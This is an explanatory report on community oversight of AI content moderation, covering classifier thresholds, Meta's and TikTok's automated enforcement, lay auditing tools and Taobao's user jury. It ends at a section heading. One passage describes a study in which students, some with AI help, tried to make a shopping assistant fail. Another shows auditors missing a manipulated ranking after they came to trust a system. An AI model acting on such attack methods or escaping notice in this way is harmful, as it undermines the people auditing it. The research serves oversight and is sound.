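# Community oversight bodies for AI moderation: what lay members can review, and the record of comparable panels

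## How automated moderation works and what a community oversight body is

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules on what people may post. It involves finding posts and accounts that break the rules, then removing them, restricting them or leaving them up. Automated moderation is the part that software does without a human deciding the individual case. Most moderation decisions were already automated in 2024, according to the Oversight Board's paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). The Board is an expert council that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

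A community oversight body, one proposed check on automated moderation, is a standing panel that reviews moderation decisions or the system that makes them. Some or all of its members are ordinary people from the affected community. These lay members serve as users or residents, without professional expertise in law, policy or machine learning. What they can usefully review depends on how a decision is made, which is easiest to see by following a single post.

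### From written rule to appeal

An Instagram user posted a pink picture to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Meta's written rules, the Community Standards, generally prohibit such nudity but make an exception for educational or medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness, so the picture was allowed under the rules.

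The software was a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort items into classes. This one had learned to recognise nudity in photos and did not work from the written rule. A classifier produces a score, roughly an estimate of how likely it is that an item belongs to a class. The picture did contain nudity, but the context made it permissible, above all the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top. The Oversight Board found that Meta's systems had failed to recognise that context.

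Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. A threshold is the score above which the system acts, and designers often set two. Codemia's *Content Moderation and Safety*, a teaching text, uses 0.95 and 0.30 as an illustration. The software acts at once on posts that score above 0.95, lets through those below 0.30, and queues the rest for human review. In the breast cancer case, the classifier's result led directly to removal.

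Software also compares new posts with material already known to break a rule, and acts on copies and near copies. Meta gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which two small wording changes to a screenshot of a misleading post make its headline accurate. People see the difference fairly easily, but a system that acts too aggressively on near matches will remove the accurate version too. Meta also lets its technology decide on reported posts it can analyse, so a user's report does not guarantee that a person will review the post.

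Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such a model can process the text of a rule together with the post, so in principle it could read the heading on the picture and apply the exception. But Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the reviewers' mistakes can pass into the software, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Arabic account of a Guardian article, reports Meta employees as saying that the language models run alongside older filtering algorithms, that thousands of constantly changing factors feed in, and that even staff struggle to establish why some decisions were made. The company may therefore be unable to tell a panel why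 a particular post was removed.

After a platform acts on a post, it notifies the user, who can appeal. The Oversight Board argues that the notice should explain the removal and state whether a person or a machine decided. It also argues that an appeal should let users add context that the first decision missed, such as satire or condemnation. The outcome can affect more than one post, because an account's history of violations can determine whether it faces heavier penalties, including limits on posting. A person may not review the appeal. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but for single posts it promises only that users can still appeal.

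Meta later changed its software to pick up contextual signals of breast cancer awareness, including text inside images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more items to human review that the system would previously have removed, so the fix depended on having people to review them.

### The two kinds of error

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against content or an account that broke no rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is rule-breaking content that the system left up. For a given classifier, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Suppose users of a small platform publish 10,000 posts in a day and 200 of them break a rule. The figures below are invented, but the tradeoff is general.

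| Threshold | Posts removed | Of these, rule-breaking | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 480 | 180 | 300 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 258 | 160 | 98 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 80 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 spares 78 harmless posts and lets 40 more violations through. Statistics can't determine whether this is an improvement, because that depends on how bad each error is, and the answer will differ between spam and death threats. Ordinary community members are as entitled to a view on this as the engineers who set the threshold.

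Human review eases the trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations. If the platform automatically removes only posts scoring above 0.95, and reviewers judge the 340 posts between 0.60 and 0.95 without error, it ends the day with 20 wrongful removals and 20 missed violations, which is better than any single threshold in the table. Real reviewers make mistakes, though, and reviewing 340 posts a day costs money. A platform that cuts its review staff without improving its classifier has to send reviewers a narrower range of scores, which increases wrongful removals or missed violations.

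The same errors can also look large or small depending on whether they are measured against all posts or only removals. At a threshold of 0.80, the 98 wrongful removals are about 1% of all posts but 38% of removals. Meta has published both kinds of figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision, the share of content acted on that did break a rule, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. By Meta's own labelling, about 9% of the items it acted on on Facebook and 8% on Instagram broke no rule.

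Precision doesn't count missed violations, and a global average hides differences between rules. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook in a quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns against applying the precision for spam to violence and incitement. An average can also hide differences between languages. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) cites documents, leaked from Meta by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, showing that the company's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. That figure is several years old and describes earlier systems, but a good overall score would not have revealed it. An outside panel needs its own random sample to check any of these numbers.

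### Meta's 2026 change, and TikTok's practice

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. Meta said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that they covered languages spoken by 98% of people online. It promised to switch only where the systems consistently did better than its current methods, and said people would still make the highest-risk decisions.

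By June, according to The Decoder, the Financial Times was reporting that language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive. The company had also told its staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Changing models matters to anyone reviewing the system because a finding about one model may not hold for its replacement, even when the written rules stay the same.

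On 25 November the Guardian published warnings from several anonymous Meta employees. According to Infobae's account, some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, and one employee called them "skeleton teams". The staff said that the software misread context, especially outside English, that its speed meant each failure affected more users, and that it had become much harder to reach a person who could reverse a decision. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* reports that one employee tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and discovered that the whole team no longer existed.

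Meta replied that its newest systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more real violations. These figures come from internal tests. Infobae found no independent check of them and no description of how Meta ran the tests, what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Meta had given the same two percentages to the Financial Times in June and repeated them in November.

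If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and both figures come from the same posts, a shifted threshold alone cannot explain the improvement, because it would have made one kind of error worse. The software would have to be better at telling posts that break the rules from posts that don't. Even so, Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose that human reviewers get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. A system with 13% fewer mistakes would get 87 wrong. If it also made twice as many decisions, the total would rise to 174, and with fewer staff to hear appeals, more of those mistakes would stand. Results could also get worse in some languages even if the average improved.

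Outside counts do not resolve the dispute. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Meta's platforms accounted for 514 of them, up from 210 in all of 2025. (Some accounts of the Guardian article attribute all 657 to Meta.) As Infobae notes, the counts cover only what one organisation could document, and they do not show that every decision was wrong or that AI caused it.

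TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Automated systems accounted for 97.4% of the removals, the highest share it has reported, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*. TikTok's press service told 1news.az that staff still review complex and disputed cases, including posts that users have reported (*TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*). The number of moderators for the EU has fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to Drecksler (2026), *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*.

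TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals in the same quarter, or about 3% of its removals. This figure does not measure the share of removals that were wrong, because it leaves out mistaken removals that users never appealed or that TikTok wrongly upheld on appeal.

### The bodies that go by the name of community oversight

People use "community oversight" for at least five arrangements, which differ in membership, access and, above all, power. The table gives the usual form of each.

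| Body | Who sits | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User jury | Users who volunteer or qualify through activity | One reported post or account at a time, with the rule | The outcome of that case, if the platform follows the vote |
| Platform council | Appointed members, usually experts | Selected cases, plus the company's answers to questions | Single decisions where rulings bind; otherwise advice |
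| Panel chosen by lot | People drawn at random, usually balanced by traits such as age and region | Briefings and testimony on a set question | Recommendations on rules or priorities |
| Volunteer community | Active members who do the moderating themselves | Everything in their own space, often including the settings of their tools | Rules, individual decisions and the tools, within the host's limits |
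| Lay seats on a mixed board | A few lay members beside experts or company staff | Whatever the board receives, sometimes in confidence | Whatever the board can change, if they carry the vote |

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known platform council. According to its own description (Oversight Board, 2026), it currently has 20 experts, makes binding decisions on individual content and issues policy recommendations to which Meta must respond. It does not meet the definition of a community oversight body, because its members sit as experts. Its experience is still relevant, since an ambitious lay panel would want similar powers.

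Volunteer communities also differ from the other bodies because they operate the moderation system themselves. Wikipedia's editors and a Reddit forum's moderators can change a filter that misfires and watch what happens next. The other bodies review a system that someone else runs, so a user jury that repeatedly overturns the same kind of wrongful removal cannot change the filter that causes it.

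A panel chosen by lot is the type most likely to resemble the population it is drawn from, but it usually considers one question and then disbands. A standing panel would need to rotate its members, and each new group would have to learn the system again. Giving lay people seats on a mixed board provides continuity, and may also give them access to confidential material that no company would show to a large jury. But they can lose every vote if they hold, for example, only two of nine seats.

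### Case review and audit

Case review means deciding whether one moderation decision was right. Reviewers need the post, the rule and enough context to apply the rule to the post. An audit examines many decisions to find out how a system behaves and how often it errs. It requires a sample that represents all the decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, and someone who can draw the sample and do the calculations.

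A body that hears appeals can review cases well and still be unable to audit the system, because appealed cases are not a representative sample. On the invented platform, at a threshold of 0.80, 98 of the 258 removals were wrongful, or 38%. Suppose 30 users appeal, mostly those with good grounds, and a careful panel reverses 24 of the decisions. Its overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that it reversed, is 80%, more than double the true share of wrongful removals, even if it judged every case correctly. The panel also never sees the 40 violations that the system missed.

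In comments to Rest of World that The Living Library reposted, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, doubted that the Oversight Board has enough resources, or a strong enough presence in different regions, to detect widespread harms, now that AI has greatly increased the volume and speed of what the Board oversees. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), published in July, was its first evaluation of large language models and covered systems from five developers. One of the three people the Board credits with leading the project was its AI and automation lead, whose technical expertise is not needed to decide single cases.

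A member firm of Ernst & Young examined the metrics in Meta's enforcement reporting, and its opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). The auditors said that their work was not meant to identify or label violating content, and they gave no assurance over Meta's enforcement. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company counted its removals as it said it would without judging whether any removal was right.

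Even changing which metrics a platform publishes can take years. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) records that an outside advisory group that assessed the company's metrics recommended publishing the accuracy of enforcement. Meta began to publish its global precision figure in 2025.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and the outlet that published it built an AI tool to help people search them. Lay members who receive such documents will need similar help.

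Case review and auditing can also be combined. A statistician draws a random sample of all the system's decisions, and lay members judge each post without knowing what the system decided. The panel reviews only individual posts, but because the sample is random, its verdicts can be used to audit the whole system. This works only if lay members can judge single posts reliably.

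## What lay members can and cannot judge

A community oversight body might ask its lay members to judge single posts. It might also ask them whether a notice is understandable, whether a rule suits the community, which groups an error harms, whether errors form a pattern, where to set the threshold and why the model erred. Researchers have tested some of these tasks separately and others not at all, so ranking them by difficulty is partly a matter of judgement. A reasonable order, from easiest to hardest, puts notices first, single posts second and the causes of errors last. The order depends on how much of the evidence members can read for themselves and how much must come from someone with data or technical access.

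Most of the research comes from related fields, where lay people have checked news stories, search results, image generators, shopping assistants and descriptions of government software. Among the main experiments, only the test of a tool called IndieLabel used a classifier that publishers apply to comments.

### Notices, posts and rules

Platforms write removal notices for ordinary users, so an ordinary user's confusion is direct evidence that a notice has failed. Members need to see the post and the exact notice the user received. A simple check is to have them read the notice once, put it away, and say which rule the post broke, which part of the post broke it, whether a person or a machine decided, and how to appeal. The experiments on lay auditing did not include this task, and the case for it rests on members being the audience for these notices. Members can't tell whether the stated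 reason is the true one, because that requires access to the record of the decision. Members of a standing panel will also learn the platform's jargon after a few months, so people who have never seen its notices will then be better test readers.

To decide whether a post broke a written rule, members need the post, the conversation around it and the full rule with its exceptions. Fact-checking is the closest task on which researchers have compared lay groups with professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles from the headline and opening sentences alone. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well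 as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, which was a modest standard because the fact-checkers often disagreed.

Groups can do well at such tasks because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If nine members each judge 70% of posts correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. But voting reduces accuracy when most members share a misunderstanding. If each member has only a 40% chance of correctly reading a joke in an unfamiliar dialect, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and adding members with the same background will lower that figure further.

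Later work was less encouraging. In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel, Sanderson and colleagues asked ordinary people and professional fact-checkers to judge popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple vote counts nor machine-learning models built on the public's ratings performed as well as the professionals, and both worked best with ratings from people who knew a lot about politics. Both studies are five years old and concern the truth of news, which often depends on facts outside the article. Lay members should find it easier to judge whether a picture falls under a nudity exception, because that depends mostly on the picture and the rule. Whether a phrase incites violence may depend on recent local events, so a panel judging such posts needs someone who speaks the language and knows the place. For any post, it helps to have a policy adviser who can explain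 the rule's terms without suggesting a verdict.

Judging whether the rule itself suits the community is harder, because members have to speak for other people. They need examples of posts that the rule covers and posts that it doesn't cover, and they need to know how the community uses the words or images involved. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows how local that knowledge can be. It reports on four design workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu, in Hawaiʻi, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. One of the paper's examples is a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook that described his welcome, the growing tensions and his death, but left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief Kalaniʻōpuʻu and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of native Hawaiians. Someone who did not know that history could easily approve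 the answer.

The educators wanted tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it presented a Western or a Native Hawaiian account, and flag problems. They also wanted to trace a source's genealogy, the line through which knowledge had passed, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. An ordinary citation tool would not show this. The workshops collected concerns and designs but did not measure how accurately the educators spotted errors. The results support giving community members a say over what counts as a good decision, but a panel with that role will still need a lawyer to identify the rules the platform cannot change.

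### Harms and patterns

A member needs to know more about people than about software to name the groups that an error would harm. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested how well non-experts do this. They analysed responses from 110 people from Prolific, an online research platform, after screening out anyone who misunderstood a short video on AI bias. Participants followed a worked example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring algorithm, then reviewed up to three of 13 descriptions of public-sector systems, such as housing allocation and immigration fraud detection. For each system, they rated the risk of a mistake on a five-point scale, picked out the groups it might hurt and chose the one that developers should focus on most. They saw an example of a possible outcome but no set of real decisions.

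The ratings varied sensibly, with average perceived risk at 4.33 for immigration fraud detection and 3.20 for a system that optimises renewable energy production. Ratings also rose with severity scores that the paper calls expert, although the research team assigned those scores itself. The relationship was weak, with each extra point of severity linked to a rise of 0.14 in perceived risk, or little more than half a point between the least and most severe systems on a five-point scale.

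Most participants (81.5%) named at least one affected group that the researchers expected, but on average they named only about 52% of the expected groups. They usually recognised harm based on race, ethnicity or national origin, but named age in only 43% of the cases where the researchers thought it relevant, and parental status in 29%. Every response on housing programmes included an expected group, compared with 29.6% of responses on a system that evaluated educational content. Moderation is probably closer to the educational content system, since it is less obvious who is harmed when a filter removes a joke or a medical photograph. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving auditors a checklist of communities to consider, though they did not test one. A panel would also need figures on enforcement by language and region, because members are unlikely to think of every group themselves.

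The same study reports a gap between noticing harm and making it a priority for change. Participants were more likely to identify veterans and parents as people at risk than to choose them as a priority for developers, while the reverse was true for poorer people. The evidence for this gap is weak. One question let people name several groups and the other asked for the most important, so the answers were bound to differ. None of the standardised residuals the study reports, which show how far a count departs from what chance would produce, reaches the usual cut-off of 2. As a simple precaution, the chair can still ask what should change, and who has the power to change it, for each harm that members identify.

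A claim about a pattern covers many decisions, but users often begin with just a few. Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for how people notice odd behaviour during ordinary use, form a theory and test it together. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a more structured way for people without technical training to audit Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The main obstacle was that a person would normally have to label thousands of comments.

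Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a user can audit Perspective. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", with extra examples near the line between toxic and nontoxic. In about 30 seconds, the tool uses ratings from the people who labelled Perspective's training data to predict how this user would rate thousands of other comments. The user then picks a topic and sees a chart of where the predictions differ from Perspective's scores. The user reads examples, selects some as evidence, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

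Seventeen non-technical participants tried the tool. They found problems that expert audits had already identified and others that had received less attention, such as Perspective under-flagging veiled hate that perpetuates stigma and over-flagging slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Participants disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected to it only as an insult, while others wanted it removed from their community altogether. More data would not settle this, because they disagreed about what the rule should be. A panel that splits this way should report the disagreement alongside any majority view.

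IndieLabel's "likely errors" are gaps between the classifier's score and a forecast of one person's opinion, so members have to read the comments before treating the gaps as errors. The tool also depends on Perspective API, which is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. The method could work with another platform's model, but it needs training data that records each labeller's ratings separately, which a company may not have kept or may refuse to share. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, announced a public version that lets users send reports to an independent database of AI flaws. An outside host like this can work without the company's cooperation, but then only public pressure can bring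 about change.

The WeAudit tool (Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to image generators and relies more on groups. Users explore and inspect images, reflect on and report what they find, then discuss and verify the findings with others. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in a field study lasting several weeks uncovered subtle failures, and that AI practitioners judged their reports good enough to act on. Discussion and verification are particularly useful for a panel because a second member can check a suspected pattern before it goes into a finding.

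Even so, neither tool can show on its own how common a pattern is. Twelve wrongful removals of posts containing a reclaimed slur would be alarming if the system had handled 15 such posts, but much less so if it had handled 15,000. To claim that one group suffers more than another, the panel needs the rate of wrongful removals for both. Members can suggest where to look, but a statistician has to supply the totals and say whether a difference could be due to chance.

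### What AI assistance does to members' judgement

A panel with thousands of decisions to search will be tempted to use AI for some of the work. Park and colleagues tested this kind of help in February 2026 with 71 students on one course at a US university. Some students came from public policy and business, but many of the fields represented were in computing, including AI and software engineering. The students were therefore probably more comfortable with software than the average community panel, although most had never tried to find faults in a system by attacking it. Each student spent 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order, trying to make a shopping assistant fail. The AI suggested messages to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted the report.

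With the AI's help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of the 71 students found no failures in either session. The students judged success themselves and no independent expert checked their verdicts, so part of the increase may have come from students being more willing to call something a failure. The AI also widened the range of attacks that each student tried. But the students together had covered every type of attack without it, which suggests that a panel can get some of the same breadth by having enough members with different ideas.

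The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, but the students judged only 51 to be successful attacks, so they evidently did not accept every flag. They were much less independent about the details. When the AI flagged a failure, they chose the same category 96% of the time and the same severity rating 81% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. With the AI's help, they rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked unaided. They may have agreed with the AI partly because it was right, but one student admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports it had drafted.

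A panel can use AI to find cases worth examining and still protect its members' judgement through blind review, in which members judge a case before seeing what the system or other reviewers decided. They can then look at the AI's assessment and use it as a reason to re-examine the case. Members should write the first draft of a finding themselves, even if it is short. The students' unaided reports had a median length of 16 words, compared with 52 in the assisted sessions. An adviser can help fill in a brief report without replacing the observation in it.

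### Thresholds and causes

Choosing a threshold requires both a value judgment and measurement, and lay members should make only the value judgment. They need to see how many wrongful removals and missed violations to expect at each setting, along with real posts that scored just above and just below it. They can then say how many wrongful removals they would accept to prevent one missed violation.

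On the invented platform, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 spares 78 harmless posts but misses 40 more violations, so it is an improvement if a missed violation is less than about twice as bad as a wrongful removal. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 spares 202 harmless posts and misses 20 more violations, so that change is an improvement if a missed violation is less than about ten times as bad. A member who considers a missed violation five times as bad should therefore prefer 0.80 to the other two settings. Members might consider a missed violation twice as bad as a wrongful removal for spam and fifty times as bad for death threats, and the platform could use a different threshold for each.

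It is unclear how consistently lay people would answer such questions. The risk ratings that Jackson and colleagues collected suggest that people can distinguish high stakes from low ones. But participants answered about mistakes in general, rather than about each of the two kinds of error, and none had to choose a setting. A panel should expect to discuss examples and may need to ask the same question in more than one way. It also needs a statistician to produce the table, because a request for "fewer mistakes" does not specify which mistakes the platform should reduce.

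Explaining why a model erred is the least suitable task for lay members working on their own. It requires knowing the model's version, its score for the post, and any other rules or signals that influenced the decision, and it often requires rerunning the system. Even Meta's staff reportedly struggle with this. A language model can produce a fluent explanation on request, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe what caused the decision.

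Research on search engines shows how a convincing system can mislead its auditors. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues ran three workshops at the University of Glasgow with 21 people, many of them students or researchers. The participants compared two ways of ranking Wikipedia articles. One largely matched keywords, and the other used a neural model to estimate how well an article's meaning fitted the query. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword system scored 0.09 and the neural one scored a perfect 1 on a measure of how well relevant results fill the top positions.

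The researchers also included a ranking they had manipulated. By then the participants had come to trust the neural system, so they examined its results less critically and missed the manipulation. The workshops did produce a wide range of concerns about how search results affect people, and participants repeatedly asked to see the data and ranking logic behind them. They could describe a ranking's effects well, but without that access they had little chance of tracing the causes. Moderation panels face a similar risk as the software improves, because a mistake is easier to overlook after a long run of correct decisions.

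Lay members can still help an engineer find a cause by proposing tests. For the breast cancer picture, they could have asked Meta to run the same image with the heading in English and then with no heading. If the system removed all three versions, the heading evidently made no difference. If it left up only the English version, the panel would have reason to suspect a problem with Portuguese. An engineer would then have to find out whether the fault was in text recognition, the training data or some later step.

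### Whether lay auditors find what experts miss

Supporters of community auditing often claim that users find problems that experts miss. The best-known example is Twitter's image-cropping software. In 2020, users noticed that its previews tended to focus on white faces and on women. *Anyone Can Audit!* reports that Lam and colleagues understood that Twitter had tested the model for gender and racial bias before deployment and found none. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) also mentions the internal audit, and traces the discovery to images a student posted on Twitter.

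Users found a fault that the company's own check of the same system had missed, so this was a real, though unplanned, comparison between the two. But the example is famous because the users were right, and we can't tell from it how many other suspicions proved unfounded or whether outside experts would have found the bias as quickly. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) records that some user-driven audits led major technology companies to change or withdraw algorithms, but these cases don't show how users compare with experts either.

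The IndieLabel study comes closer to a fair test because Lam and colleagues could compare its results with earlier expert audits of Perspective. Participants reproduced known findings and added new ones. However, the experts had worked at different times and with different methods. A stronger test would give lay people and experts the same amount of time with the same version of the classifier, then have independent judges check every report without knowing who wrote it. The paper also calls the new issues "underreported", which is a weaker claim than "unknown to experts".

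For WeAudit, the practitioners' approval shows that users' reports were useful, but not whether a team of specialists would have found the same failures. Zhao and colleagues found that Hawaiian educators had knowledge that outsiders would probably lack, but did not compare them with another group of auditors. Park and colleagues compared students with and without AI help, and did not include an expert group either.

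Jackson and colleagues used a list of groups from researchers as their benchmark, so their analysis could not reveal what the researchers had missed. When participants named a group that was not on the list, the analysis counted it as a false positive. Some of those answers may have been careless, and others may have identified a harm the researchers had overlooked. The Glasgow workshops used a different kind of benchmark, since the researchers knew what they had manipulated, and the participants did badly.

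The evidence therefore supports adding lay auditors to an expert audit, especially to suggest what to investigate. It does not support replacing the experts, or assuming that a system is sound because a lay panel found nothing wrong.

### Sorting the tasks

In the table, "alone" means that members need the material but no specialist to interpret it.

| Task | Suitability for lay members | What they need to see | Help required |
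|---|---|---|---|
| Is the notice understandable? | Alone | The notice as sent, and the post | None for clarity; a staff member to confirm that the stated reason is true |
| Did the post break a written rule? | Alone for most posts; with support where language, local events or law matter | The post, its conversation, and the rule with its exceptions | A local speaker or policy adviser who does not suggest a verdict |
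| Does the rule suit the community? | With support | Posts that the rule catches and spares, and views from across the community | A facilitator, and a lawyer on what the law requires |
| Which groups does an error harm? | With support | Examples of errors and their consequences, and a checklist of groups | An analyst to break down figures by language and region |
| Do errors form a pattern? | With support | Many decisions, a search tool, and totals for comparison | A statistician and someone to prepare the data |
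| Where should the threshold sit? | With support, and only to weigh the two kinds of error | Expected errors at each setting, and posts close to each threshold | A statistician to estimate the errors |
| Why did the model err? | Unsuitable, except for proposing tests | The results of rerunning altered posts | An engineer with access to the system |

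## The record of user juries and of Wikipedia's control of its bots

Companies have been handing cases to juries of users for more than a decade, mostly in China and in online games. Some juries decided millions of shopping disputes, social media cases or complaints about players. They usually attracted plenty of volunteers, and some worked very fast. It is much less clear how often they were right, because hardly anyone checked their verdicts against an independent answer. Wikipedia's volunteers instead decide which software may edit the encyclopedia, and they can stop it when it goes wrong.

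### Taobao's public jury

Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, opened its Public Jury in 2012. In a typical case, a buyer complained that goods did not match their description, the seller refused a refund, and the buyer chose whether Taobao's staff or the jury would decide. The jury also received cases closer to content moderation, such as those about aggressive language in reviews. By the end of 2018, about 1.7 million people had cast over 100 million votes on 16 million cases.

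*Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, gives the fullest account of how the user jury worked. Volunteers needed an account more than a year old and a good credit history on the site, and they had to complete training and pass an exam before judging a given type of case. They saw the evidence from both sides with the names hidden. It included product photos, delivery receipts and the chat between buyer and seller, according to Liu's *You Be the Judge*. Jurors voted separately and could not discuss the case. They earned points for each case whether or not they agreed with the majority, so they gained nothing by guessing how others would vote.

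The first side to collect a set number of votes won. Taobao required 16 votes at first, cut this to 7 in August 2017 and went back to 16 in January 2018. A case needed 7 to 13 jurors when the threshold was 7 votes, and 16 to 31 when it was 16. Taobao enforced the result by freezing the payment or taking money from the seller's deposit, and the loser could appeal to Taobao's staff.

Kwan and colleagues obtained the records of every transaction dispute the jury decided between June 2016 and February 2018. More than 155,500 jurors cast 6.2 million votes on over 630,000 cases (the paper's data section gives 618,329). The median case took 73 minutes to resolve, compared with three or four business days for Taobao's staff.

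Sellers complained that the jury was unfair to them because about 80% of jurors were buyers. To test this, the researchers compared how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. Seller jurors were about four percentage points more likely than buyers to side with the seller, a relative difference of roughly 10%, since sellers received only about 40% of votes overall. The gap was about a third larger in cases where the first few votes were split. The comparison can't show which group was biased, or whether both were, because nobody knows how an impartial juror would have voted.

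Experience reduced the gap, but very slowly. For jurors with no experience it was about 23 percentage points. The researchers' estimate for a juror with *p* experience points is roughly

gap = 23.4 − 1.86 × ln(1 + *p*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and each transaction dispute earned 10 points. By this formula the gap is still about 17 points after three cases, 10.5 after a hundred and 6 after a thousand. The paper's headline result, a 95% reduction, applies to the experience behind the median *vote*, and the juror who cast that vote had judged more than 10,000 cases. The median *juror* judged three during the whole period. A small core did most of the work, with the most active 10% of jurors casting over 90% of the votes.

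Biased jurors losing interest and leaving could explain part of the difference, so the researchers also followed the same jurors over time. The gap still narrowed, but in the period when seven votes decided a case, the narrowing was statistically clear only among jurors who had been active on at least 25 days. A community panel can't expect practice alone to remove its members' loyalties, and a member who reviews 50 cases a month would need almost 17 years to reach 10,000.

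Larger juries did not remove the bias, partly because extra votes do not cancel out a leaning that most jurors share. Larger juries on Taobao were also less experienced, because veterans responded first. In the seven-vote period, the first person to vote on a case had about 242,500 points on average, and the thirteenth had about 76,300.

The researchers built a simulation to estimate how this bias affected verdicts. Under the seven-vote rule, it changed the outcome of at most about 2% of cases, because most cases were not close. Moving to 16 votes more than doubled the votes per case but reduced the affected outcomes by only 4.5% to 17%, depending on which side was assumed to be biased. Doubling the recruitment of new jurors increased the affected outcomes. The most effective change was to send a case only to experienced jurors if its first five votes split three to two, which cut the affected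 outcomes by 41% to 71%. A much smaller panel could do the same by passing its split decisions to longer-serving members.

Taobao also showed returning jurors how their earlier cases had ended. Jurors voted in a more partisan way after seeing their side lose more often than they thought it should. A one-standard-deviation increase in such losses widened the gap by about six percentage points. A panel has good reasons to tell members how their cases ended, but showing them only wins and losses may make them more partisan.

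None of this shows how often the jury was right. Kwan and colleagues say these disputes had no "correct outcome" to check the jury against, and suggest comparing its decisions with those of customer service staff as a next step. About 76% of votes matched the majority of the other jurors on the case, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. The records marked fewer than 100 cases as appealed, but losers may have thought an appeal pointless or not worth the trouble for a cheap item. In *How Does Evidence Persuade Crowd Jurors?*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) say it is also still unclear how jurors weigh evidence, which they are studying on a second-hand shopping site.

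Taobao's jurors had some influence on the rules. Liu reports that their feedback led to changes in more than 140 policies in 2013 alone. In 2015 the company added what it called a House of Representatives, in which buyers and sellers with good credit scores could vote on proposed rules. They voted on 42 rules in under two years, with over 10,000 votes on each. Taobao chose the questions and kept the most important rules off the ballot. The main site was using the jury widely by 2020, and Liu says that Xianyu, Taobao's second-hand market, now uses it frequently.

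### Juries for reviews, posts and videos

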